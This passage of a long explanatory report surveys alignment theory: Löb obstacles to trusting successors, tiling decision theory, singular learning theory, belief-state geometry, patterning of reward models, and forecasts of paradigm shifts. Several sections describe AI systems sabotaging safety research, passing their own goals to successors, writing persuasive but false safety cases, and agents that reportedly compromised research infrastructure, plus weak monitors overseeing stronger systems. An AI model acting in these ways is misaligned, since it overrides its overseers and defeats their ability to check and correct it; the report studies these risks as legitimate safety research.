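The agent could therefore trust its successor about every action only if it could prove that every action is safe, including poisoning a city's water. If $T$ proves only true statements, the agent can't prove this, so it can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

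An agent can approve a successor that trusts less mathematics than it does. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the principle that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same principle about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_9$, which can approve one that uses $T_8$. Each generation has to trust less mathematics than the last, even though it is supposed to be more capable. The tenth descendant uses $T_0$ and can't approve another successor of this kind. Starting from a stronger system allows more generations, but the chain still ends.

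A designer could avoid the problem by programming the agent to accept any successor that demands proofs in $T$. This rule would let the chain continue indefinitely, even though no agent in it could show that its successor's actions would be safe. The rule would also stop later generations from adopting a better logic.

### What theorists have solved

No language model acts only on proofs, but the obstacle may extend beyond proof-based reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein expected practical agents to reason with uncertainty, and pointed out that many of the same difficulties had carried over to early attempts at probabilistic logic. The difficulties also don't depend on unlimited computing power. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He also used it to show how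 such agents can cooperate by writing proofs about one another.

Probabilistic reasoning helps in some ways. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, from 2013, introduced an approach by Paul Christiano in which a system can reason about its own probabilities without contradiction, as long as it knows them only approximately. The same year, Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That removed one barrier, but he did not prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors.

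Demski, Hsia and Rapoport began to fill this gap in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They ask when a property "tiles", meaning that an agent with the property has no motive to change it. Many decision rules fail this test. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. An ordinary agent refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, though, being an agent that would pay is worth $45 on average, so the ordinary agent would like to rewrite itself. An agent that follows updateless decision theory does whatever it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays and has no reason to change.

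In one version of updateless decision theory, an agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues proved that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that how agents think affects their rewards only through what they do. But this agent never has to trust a later decision, because it has already chosen all its responses.

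A second version is more realistic because it decides one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability $q$ to its other choice being red, then red is worth $5q$ and green is worth $10(1-q)$. When $q$ is above two thirds, it picks red even though pressing green twice would earn more, so it would have a good reason to modify itself.

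Demski and colleagues therefore had to assume that such failures don't occur. Under that and several other assumptions, they proved that the second version does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The agent knows what rule it will use to choose later but not what it will choose, so the result stays within the limit on prediction that Deep Blue's programmers faced.

The assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one situation. The agent must also know the value of its best future option, or overestimate it, before knowing what that option is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even if these assumptions hold, an agent that doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself could still do so when it is indifferent. The theorem is also about an agent keeping its own way of making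 decisions, which is very different from a transformer approving a smarter system of another kind.

They want to extend the theory to agents that are unsure of the results of calculations they haven't finished, as all real reasoners are. They have conjectures about how to do this, but expect even the improved theorems to remain very unrealistic.

Research on software verification offers a less ambitious approach. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that a program should be allowed to modify itself only with a proof for each modification, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes the idea worth revisiting. If a fixed checker outside the program inspects each proof, the program never has to prove that its own logic is sound in general. This could work well for a property such as "never writes to this folder", but not for "never deceives its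 users" until somebody can state that property formally.

### Rerunning the experiments

Researchers who study today's language models, by contrast, expect their work to help directly, because people can repeat the experiments on a new system, and indirectly, because language models will help build it.

Tests that look only at behaviour transfer most easily. A test that gives a system a chance to cheat, and records whether it does, doesn't depend on layers or attention. Training experiments need more adaptation, but researchers can keep the same design, teaching the new system to misbehave in one narrow setting and measuring how far the misbehaviour spreads. Some interpretability methods may also carry over. Sparse autoencoders rely on the fact that a language model needs only a little of its knowledge at any moment, which is probably true of any general system. Studies of chains of thought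 are the clearest example of work that doesn't carry over.

If AI systems do most of the work, rerunning hundreds of experiments could be cheap. Repeating a published study is the kind of well-defined task that OpenAI's research intern is supposed to handle. But experimenting on a new architecture also requires new inference code to run it, and the agents failed on inference code three times out of four. Researchers would also need access to the new system, and enough time to study it before its developers put it to use or let it design another.

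Even if a test can be rerun on a new kind of system, its results may not mean what they did before. A questionnaire that reliably identifies sycophantic language models might predict nothing about such a system. It works on language models because those that give certain answers also tend to flatter users. According to the persona selection model, language models learned this association from human text. A system that never learned from human text could give all the right answers and still flatter its users.

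Researchers can check for this by training a sycophantic version of the new system and seeing whether the questionnaire detects it. This is useful, but sycophancy trained into a system may differ from sycophancy that develops on its own. The same doubt applies to experiments on language models, and nobody knows whether it would be greater or smaller for a new design. If systems that learn about the same world form similar concepts, they may also generalize similarly, but the evidence on convergence is much stronger for similar concepts than for similar generalization.

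Even if researchers have to establish every finding again, they will know from the old experiments what to look for. For example, training a language model to cheat can make it malicious in other ways. Researchers who know this will test for it in the new system, and might not have thought to otherwise.

### When aligned models build the successor

Indirect transfer doesn't require the two systems to be similar. If language models do much of the design work, their alignment matters whatever kind of system they build. A badly misaligned model could sabotage safety research or give its successor goals that suit the model and not its users. Developers might still get useful work out of such a model by monitoring it closely or offering it something in exchange for cooperation, but they would be much better off with one they could trust.

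A model that designs its successor must have no hidden aims of its own, but it must also do its best on work that people can't easily check and report its failures. Even a model that is trying to help could do as much damage as a saboteur if it declares the successor safe too early.

Current agents don't always stay within their limits. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.

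Judging success is harder than containing the agents. Checking works well in mathematics because mathematicians agree on what counts as an error, so mistakes come to light quickly. OpenAI published a set of results from an internal model on October 6, including formal versions of many proofs. According to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. An argument that a new kind of system is aligned has no comparable standard, and a mistake in it might go unnoticed until the system is in use. Using people's verdicts to train AI systems that do research is also risky, because a model rewarded whenever people accept its safety case learns to write safety cases that persuade people, whether or not they are correct.

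Trusted language models could also monitor the successor, which should work as long as they understand what it is doing. A monitor much weaker than the successor would be like a weak chess player, who can tell whether a grandmaster's move is legal but often can't tell whether a sacrifice is sound.

The theorists may be too pessimistic about accumulating risk, because they calculate it as if every mistake were permanent. An aligned designer could find and repair its predecessor's mistakes, so errors need not accumulate. But a designer that has lost the original aims has no reason to restore them, so the early generations matter most.

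Better alignment may also have a drawback, since a more cooperative model is more useful to developers racing to build its successor. Indirect transfer also doesn't avoid the problem of Vingean reflection, because a language model must still decide whether to trust a successor whose behavior it can't predict. Even an aligned model would have to make that decision with no better theory than people have given it.

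### Leaving theory for AI systems to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), the alignment writer Vladimir Nesov argues that a research programme can be worth pursuing even if people leave it very incomplete, because they could direct future AIs to continue it. Without such programmes, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. He thinks the argument applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, which are less likely than interpretability to be useful soon.

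This would partly answer the objection, raised by MIRI's retreat from agent theory, that a theory is useless unless somebody finishes it. If AI systems can do decades of research in a few years, they might finish a theory in time even if people working alone could not.

One critic replied that short timelines still reduce the value of long-term research, probably by a factor of about ten. A half-finished paper on decision theory is better than nothing, but the hours spent on it could have gone into safety work on existing models or into policy. At that discount, long-term theory is the better choice only if finishing it would be worth more than ten times as much as the alternative. The factor of ten is a guess, but this is the right comparison to make. The critic also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they already do, and warned that a mistaken programme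 could lead AI researchers in the wrong direction.

Others doubted that anyone would follow the programme. The leading companies control most of the computing power, so their managers may decide which problems AI systems work on, and unfashionable theory could be neglected. One reply was that outsiders can already use publicly available models to work on any problem they like. That holds only while companies keep selling access to models close to their best. If progress speeds up, being three months behind could become a serious handicap.

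The most basic objection is that AI systems may not be trustworthy enough to finish alignment theory. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated part of this objection in 2014, when they warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it is. For example, because people have probability theory, they could ask an AI system for better and better approximations to an ideal Bayesian reasoner and judge the results against that ideal. Without the theory, they could only ask for good ways to revise confidence in a claim, and would struggle to recognize a right answer.

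Their warning supports Nesov's conclusion for theory that states a problem precisely, but weakens it for theory that describes one only vaguely. *Understanding Trust* is a good example of precise theory. It lists the assumptions that need weakening, and a computer could check any proof that does without them. An AI system could work on that problem with little risk of misleading anyone about whether the theorem holds. People would still have to decide whether the theorem's definitions describe the successor they are being asked to approve.

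## Can a general theory of learning be both durable and usable?

Theories of learning fall between transformer-specific theory and agent theory. They assume that a system is a neural network that learned its weights from data, but not that it uses attention or maximizes expected utility. If laws exist at this level, they could still hold after transformers are replaced, and developers could learn something from them about the systems they train.

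### Why assume a trained network?

The search for such laws is called the science of deep learning, and some alignment researchers think it best balances robustness and tractability. They consider it safer to assume that future systems will be neural networks than to assume that those systems will resemble today's language models or maximize expected utility. The assumption seems safest if transformative AI arrives soon, because a rival to neural networks would then have little time to catch up.

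A law that holds for all trained networks also holds for the ones we already have, so researchers can look for such a law now and discard any candidate that experiments contradict.

A theory that assumes a trained network can also address the possibility, which agent theory mostly leaves out, that a network may do well in training for reasons its developers never intended. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper, argues that most alignment techniques work by changing the training data. The data shape the structures that form inside the network, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations. Developers who rely on these techniques therefore need to understand each of these steps. The paper also considers the opposing views that alignment does not need this understanding and that nobody will be able to get it.

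One proposed law, the quantization model of neural scaling, shows how such knowledge could help. Under this model, a network learns a series of separate skills, starting with the most useful. If a small, easily learned skill could make a network far more intelligent in general, the network should learn it early, making a sudden leap late in training less likely. Researchers dispute the model, but they can test it on today's networks.

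At best, a theory of learning can help developers instil the goals they have chosen for an AI system, but it cannot establish which goals the system should have.

### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, is the main example of a general theory of learning in alignment research. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$ over the possible settings $w$ of a network's weights. After $n$ examples, the learner gives each setting a probability proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is the average loss (prediction error) per example.

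To compare two solutions, we add up these values over the region $U$ of weight settings around each one. The negative logarithm of the total is the region's free energy:

$$F = -\log \int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw \;\approx\; nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $L$ is the average loss of the solution at the centre of the region, and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient. Learning favours the region with the lower free energy. The approximation leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, which can delay or prevent a switch between solutions.

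The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

Suppose a model has two weights, which differ from their best values by $u$ and $v$:

- If the excess loss is $u^2+v^2$, both weights matter. The settings within $\varepsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$.
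- If the excess loss is $(u+v)^2$, we can raise one weight and lower the other without any effect. The settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$.

If the data determine all $d$ weights of a model, then $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks are highly redundant, so their $\lambda$ can be far smaller than $d/2$.

The volume also explains the second term of the formula. After $n$ examples, the learner can detect differences in loss of about $1/n$. The settings that remain plausible fill a volume proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda \log n$. A solution with a larger $\lambda$ occupies a smaller volume and so takes more information to specify, which is the sense in which $\lambda$ measures effective complexity.

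*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates. This means $\lambda$ doesn't depend on how an engineer writes down the weights, which is useful in a theory meant to cover many designs.

### When a complex solution overtakes a simple one

Suppose a network could learn a simple solution with $L = 0.02$ and $\lambda = 10$, or a complex one with $L = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 100$. With natural logarithms, their free energies are:

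| Examples | Simple solution | Complex solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 292 | 1,021 |
| 104,000 | 2,196 | 2,195 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,138 | 11,382 |

The preferred solution switches near $n = 104{,}000$, where the simple solution's extra loss equals the complex solution's extra complexity penalty, $0.01\,n = 90 \log n$. The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 100,000 examples the odds are more than $10^{15}$ to 1 in favour of the simple solution, and at 108,000 they are similarly high in favour of the complex one.

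Suppose the network scores answers to questions. The simple solution is to prefer the longer answer, and the complex one is to prefer the correct answer. With 50,000 examples, a Bayesian learner would learn to prefer longer answers, even though preferring correct ones fits the examples better. Its developers would see a fairly low loss and might not notice the problem until someone gave the network a long wrong answer to score.

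If longer answers are always the correct ones in the training data, both solutions have the same loss. The odds in favour of length are then $n^{90}$ to 1, and more examples of the same kind only strengthen the preference. The developers would have to add long wrong answers to the data.

Some safety guarantees assume that training gets close enough to the best possible behaviour. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* that a simpler, misaligned solution can prevent this for as long as the benefit of its lower complexity outweighs its extra loss. They suggest that this could also produce the instrumental goals that agent theory predicts. A general habit of seeking resources may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, so a learner might adopt the habit even where it earns less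 reward. They have not tested this, but it would base the prediction on how systems learn instead of on assumptions about preferences.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a large network, and the mathematics is still far from making that possible. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for networks with only three layers. Researchers instead estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They add random noise to the trained weights while taking gradient steps to lower the loss, and record how much the loss rises on average.

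Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked such estimates against a direct measurement of how much rounding a model's weights can tolerate. A solution with a small $\lambda$ needs less precise weights, so it should tolerate more rounding. They rounded the weights of Pythia transformers with up to 6.9 billion parameters until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated $\lambda$, with an $R^2$ of about 0.98. They caution that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values.

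Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether the geometry reflects what a network's parts do. They gave Pythia-1B, which has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, strings of nested brackets to close. They identified a circuit of 26 components by intervening on the model, without using singular learning theory. They then compared estimates of $\lambda$ for all 144 components with the damage from removing each one. The rank correlation was 0.64, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

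It fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Researchers who used $\lambda$ to find the important parts of a model could therefore get very different results from artificial and natural text.

Two other findings cast doubt on how the theory is used at this scale. The standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so its estimate described a much wider area than the solution itself. When Ji and colleagues restricted the samples to where the predictions stayed nearly the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate, and the correction for everything else was typically about 0.03%. Curvature is an older, better understood quantity that researchers can use without singular learning theory.

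These results come from one model and one synthetic task. The link with compressibility suggests that the usual estimates capture something real about a model as a whole, but they are a much less reliable guide to what an individual component does.

Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between the best possible average reward and the agent's own, and proved a version of the free-energy formula for it. Their theorem covers agents that learn from their own earlier attempts, but it requires that no attempt earn more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. That condition holds in a deterministic world with an optimal policy available, but it often fails when outcomes depend partly on chance.

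They tested the prediction on a network with 15 convolutional layers, which controlled a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In some episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. The mouse typically went through three stages. The table gives the average estimate of $\lambda$ over 25 training runs.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated $\lambda$ |
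|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Heads straight for the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each change of stage while $\lambda$ rose, as the theory predicts. A developer who stopped training at the second stage would have a mouse that looked for the corner and often found cheese. Later in the third stage, $\lambda$ slowly fell although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. This suggests that the network was finding a simpler way to represent the same policy, a change that a test of behaviour alone would have missed.

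### Does real training behave like Bayesian learning?

A Bayesian learner takes every possible setting of a network's weights into account at once, while gradient descent uses only information from settings near the current one. Critics object that this difference can determine what the network learns.

Parity problems show why. A network is given a long string of bits and has to report whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. If it leaves out even one bit of that subset, it does no better than guessing, so the gradient doesn't indicate that it is close. For a large subset, training would take impractically long, even though the solution is short and fits the data perfectly.

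Other solutions come in pieces that each reduce the loss. Suppose a piece that needs $k$ weights set correctly together takes about $2^k$ steps to find. A solution that needs 30 weights all set together would take about a billion steps, while one made of three useful pieces of ten weights each would take only about 3,000. The free-energy formula doesn't distinguish between these cases because it compares only finished solutions.

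Researchers who use the theory have two replies. The first is that the local version of $\lambda$ describes the area around the weights that training found, so measuring it doesn't require training to have searched all possible weights. This justifies using $\lambda$ to describe a trained network, but not to predict which network training will produce.

The other reply is that the Bayesian account is an idealized model that should be judged by its predictions. Elliott and colleagues, who take this view, predicted that training by gradient descent would move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, and it did. They acknowledge that the exact relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient descent is an open problem, and that the theory still has to account for local search.

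The experiment supports the theory, but the test was fairly easy to pass, because almost any measure of complexity would rise when the mouse began to take the cheese's position into account. A harder test would be to check the formula's prediction of how many examples it takes for one solution to replace another. But no theory yet converts steps of gradient descent into Bayesian examples, so a mismatch would be hard to interpret. Even the critics regard the Bayesian case as a useful starting point. For now, the theory gives developers a reason to look for simple solutions that fit their data too well, but they can't use it to predict when training will move away from one.

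### The geometry of beliefs

Computational mechanics, which began in physics, makes a more specific prediction. When data come from a process with hidden states, a good predictor must keep track of a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything seen so far.

Let $\eta$ be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be a matrix that gives the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another. After seeing $x$, the ideal predictor updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

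$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a machine has hidden states A and B. In state A it emits a 0 with probability 0.8 and otherwise a 1. In state B these probabilities are reversed. After each token, it stays in the same state with probability 0.9. A predictor that starts out undecided should end up with these beliefs:

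| Tokens seen | Probability that the machine is in state A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0, 0 | 84% |
| 0, 1 | 43% |
| 1, 0 | 57% |

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line, and with three, it is a point in a triangle, where the beliefs that can arise often form a fractal pattern. Computational mechanics predicts that if we record a trained network's activations for many sequences, some fixed linear map (plus a constant shift) will turn them into this pattern.

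*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tested this on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The fractal appeared in a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's final residual stream, although the network had learned only to predict the next token and had never been shown the hidden states.

In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on Mess3 and two other processes. The trained networks represented the predicted geometry largely regardless of architecture. Networks with random weights fitted it poorly, so training had created the pattern.

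A classical model of the other two processes would need infinitely many hidden states. The mathematics of quantum theory, or a generalization of it, describes these processes in a few dimensions, and the networks found these descriptions. The networks were ordinary software, and "quantum" refers only to the mathematics.

This is stronger evidence for a theory than finding that two networks look alike, because the theory specifies the shape in advance. But the processes were small and artificial, and the researchers knew exactly how each one worked. Nobody can calculate the geometry a large language model ought to have, because the hidden states behind human writing are unknown.

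A linear map also shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it. Ji and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the depth of nesting from Pythia-1B even before the model was trained. They also cite work in which bracket-matching transformers carried readable information that the models didn't use.

Architecture still affects how a network forms its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) points out that attention combines the contributions of earlier tokens in parallel, whereas the exact update goes through them in order. A single attention layer can start from the average belief and add a separate correction for each token, which shrinks as the token gets older. After two 0s from our machine, it would add 24 points for the latest token and 19 for the earlier one, reaching 93% instead of the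 exact 84%. The rest of the network would have to correct the error. Researchers may therefore be able to use computational mechanics to work out what to look for in a new architecture, but not how that architecture computes it.

Ordinary training may not always produce a full belief state either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as a summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. It proposes also training transformers to predict their own next internal state, so that they learn such a summary.

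### Which shifts would the theories survive?

Singular learning theory requires weights that can vary smoothly and a score that training improves, while computational mechanics requires a system that has learned to predict well, by whatever method.

| Shift | Singular learning theory | Computational mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture | Should survive, with tests on transformers and convolutional networks | Survives in small tests on transformers and recurrent networks |
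| Reinforcement learning on self-generated data | Survives under restrictive conditions, with a test on a small grid | Uncertain, because a reward may not require good predictions |
| Learning without gradients | The geometry remains, but its link to training would need a new justification | Should survive if the system still learns to predict |
| Hand-written search | Mostly fails, because there is no training to explain | Gives the ideal beliefs, but no reason to expect the program to store them in this form |

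Reinforcement learning is the most pressing of these shifts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends belief states from passive predictors to agents that receive perceptions and choose actions. It replaces the matrix for each token with one for each combination of perception and action, and shows that when several agents interact, each agent's beliefs are a component of the whole group's beliefs. But an agent that learns only from rewards might discard any information that doesn't affect those rewards.

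Evolution and other gradient-free methods can also search locally, so the same objection to singular learning theory would apply to them as to gradient descent. For a brain-like learner such as the one Byrnes describes, researchers could still study how its reward depends on its adjustable connections, but they would have to check again whether the learner moves between solutions in the order the formula predicts.

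Hand-written programs have no weights, but *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) offers a partial way around this. It allows a program's instructions to be slightly random, which turns a discrete list of programs into a smooth space with a geometry. Two programs that give identical outputs can then differ in complexity, and a Bayesian learner can prefer one of them. This could matter for a system that learns programs from data. But an AI designer that writes a search program directly can choose any version, and the theory gives no reason to expect the simpler one.

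### From theory to an alignment method

Singular learning theory has led to one method with an application to alignment, called patterning. It starts from a desired change in behaviour and works out how to reweight the training data to produce it. *Patterning* (2026) introduced the method on small transformers. In one experiment, two different algorithms could both balance parentheses well on the training data. Performance on that data therefore could not show which algorithm the network had learned, just as the imaginary maze robot's reward could not show what the robot had learned. Patterning steered the network towards a chosen algorithm.

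Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a reward model, the kind of network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Their model, based on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, tended to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Patterning corrected this in four steps:

1. They sampled many slightly altered copies of the trained model.
2. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they measured whether the copies that did better on that pair also did better on test questions where the correct answer was the plainer one.
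3. They gave more weight to pairs that would help on these hard questions, and less to pairs that would help only where style and correctness agreed.
4. They trained the model again on the reweighted data.

If $\chi$ is the matrix of these measured effects and $d\mu$ is the desired change, the weight of pair $j$ is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest reweighting with the desired effect, and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

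Accuracy on the hard questions rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On easy questions, where style favored the correct answer, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. These results were about as good as the best published result of SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features with sparse autoencoders and needs no training.

As a side effect, accuracy fell by 44 points on easy, harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Patterning had cut the average weight to 0.27 for 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal, and Wang and colleagues suspected this was the cause. When they reset these weights to 1 and trained again, the model regained about two thirds of the lost accuracy. They could find and test this likely cause because each weight belongs to a particular training example.

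The weights also worked on other sizes of Gemma 2 without new measurements, raising accuracy on hard questions by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. On Llama 3.1 8B, which is also a transformer, accuracy rose by only 2.8 points. The method should be usable on many kinds of network, but developers may have to repeat the measurements for each family. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the measurements took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs.

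It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to singular learning theory. Patterning is closely related to influence functions, an older way to estimate how individual training examples affect a model. Wang and colleagues also made changes far larger than their equations can accurately describe. They used the theory to choose the direction of the change, and found by experiment that a large step in that direction helped. The result shows that the method can be useful, but it does not test the free-energy formula.

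More data may also solve this problem better. Wang and colleagues report that a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 93.5% on the same hard questions. Patterning is more attractive where developers can't get that much new data.

Computational mechanics has so far been more useful for describing networks than for changing them. A developer might one day use it to find a model's belief about whether it is being tested, but would first need a good account of the hidden states involved.

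Patterning is similarly limited because it needs a measurable target. Wang and colleagues could build one because a test can vary an answer's style while keeping its content the same. They expect sycophancy and reward hacking to be harder to specify because these are harder to separate from signs of real quality. For deception, developers would need examples that reliably distinguish an honest system from one that only appears honest, and neither theory provides them.

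## How should the chance of a paradigm shift affect which theory to build?

Developers can learn the most about current models from theories that assume a transformer, but broader theories are more likely to still apply after a paradigm shift. How researchers should divide their effort between the two depends partly on how likely such a shift is before the first transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

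### The Lindy estimate

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander estimates the timing from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to go on. If a paradigm is $t$ years old, the chance that it lasts at least $s$ more years is

$$P(\text{lasts } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

The formula follows if we assume that we are observing the paradigm at a random moment in its life. Let its total life be $T$ years, so that the fraction already over is $u = t/T$. Under this assumption, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The paradigm lasts more than $s$ further years if $T > t+s$, which means $u < t/(t+s)$, and the chance of that is $t/(t+s)$.

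The transformer turned nine in 2026. Setting $s = 9$ gives one half, so the median forecast is nine more years. Setting $s = 3$ gives 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance of replacement within three years. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median is sixteen years and the 25% point comes after a little over five. The formula also gives figures for the other discoveries on his list:

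| Discovery | Age in 2026 | Replaced within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2 | 60% | 71% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 4 | 43% | 56% | 71% |
| Transformer | 9 | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Deep learning | 16 | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| Neural networks | about 70 | 4% | 7% | 13% |

The chance of a shift therefore depends on what the theory is about. Chains of thought have been in use for only two years, so by this estimate a theory about them is much more likely to lose its subject soon than a theory about neural networks in general.

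Wentworth used a different rule at the end of 2022. The transformer had arrived about five years after the deep learning boom began, and another five years had passed since, so he thought the next shift was already slightly late. The Lindy formula gave transformers a 56% chance of lasting four more years from that point, and they did. One case barely tests the formula, but Wentworth also planned to revise his forecast in the way Lindy's Law implies, by expecting a much longer wait if another year or two passed without a shift.

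The assumption of a random moment is doubtful because the pace of the search for new paradigms isn't steady. Alexander considers whether the easy discoveries are gone. He thinks growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for this and that AI systems will soon add to the effort, so he treats the formula as an upper bound on the wait.

But he also expects leading companies not to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If they switch only after scaling stalls, the chance of a shift by 2029 can't be higher than the chance of a stall by then. In that case, anyone who puts the chance of a stall below 25% should put the chance of a shift below 25% too.

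But companies have made smaller changes while scaling still worked. Alibaba and Moonshot replaced most of the full attention in their models, and OpenAI reportedly added loops to Astra. Alexander's claim is more plausible for a change that would force a company to start again than for one it can make a few layers at a time.

### Who expects a shift?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects scaling to be enough. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview, he restated a hypothesis he has held since 2017. It holds that progress depends on computing power, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at larger scales, and numerical stability, and that clever new methods matter little. He gave a 90% chance that within ten years AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center".

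This forecast is about capabilities and doesn't imply that transformers will last. Architecture is not on Amodei's list, so a company could change it without contradicting his forecast. He also expects reinforcement learning to keep scaling, which could be a paradigm shift for persona theories even if the architecture stays the same.

Remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seem to support both sides. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he called betting against the scaling of language models "quite misguided", though he conceded that the models seem much worse than people at very long tasks requiring judgment. In another 2026 talk, he bet that there was a new architecture to find that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes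 that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, took this as an admission of defeat. But Altman was answering a question about undervalued areas of research, and he added that current models were finally good enough to help with the search. His two views are compatible, because transformers could keep improving and still be replaced by something better.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, leans towards the view that artificial general intelligence will need one or two more big breakthroughs, and he thought it was five to ten years away. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that the breakthroughs would probably concern continual learning, memory and long-term planning, but he was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of the final system. If he is right, theory about language models would still describe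 part of that system, though perhaps not the part that plans. Wentworth guessed in 2022 that deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance short of human level. Byrnes expects a larger change, to a brain-like learner.

The questions on forecasting sites don't match the ones alignment researchers need to ask. *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a play-money market on Manifold, gave a 44% chance in early 2026. It counts a model as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing between positions, and it accepts linear attention. By that definition Kimi K3 is a transformer, although most of its layers don't use full attention. The chance of a shift that matters to the theory of attention heads could therefore be well above 56%, the market's implied chance that the first AGI won't be a transformer.

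Forecasts also differ between the sites, and neither of these two deserves much weight. In late 2025, 19 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) gave a 98% chance that transformers would still lead on January 1, 2027. A 2026 copy of Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, which follows a bet between two researchers on nearly the same question, showed a 64% chance.

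### Investment in new architectures

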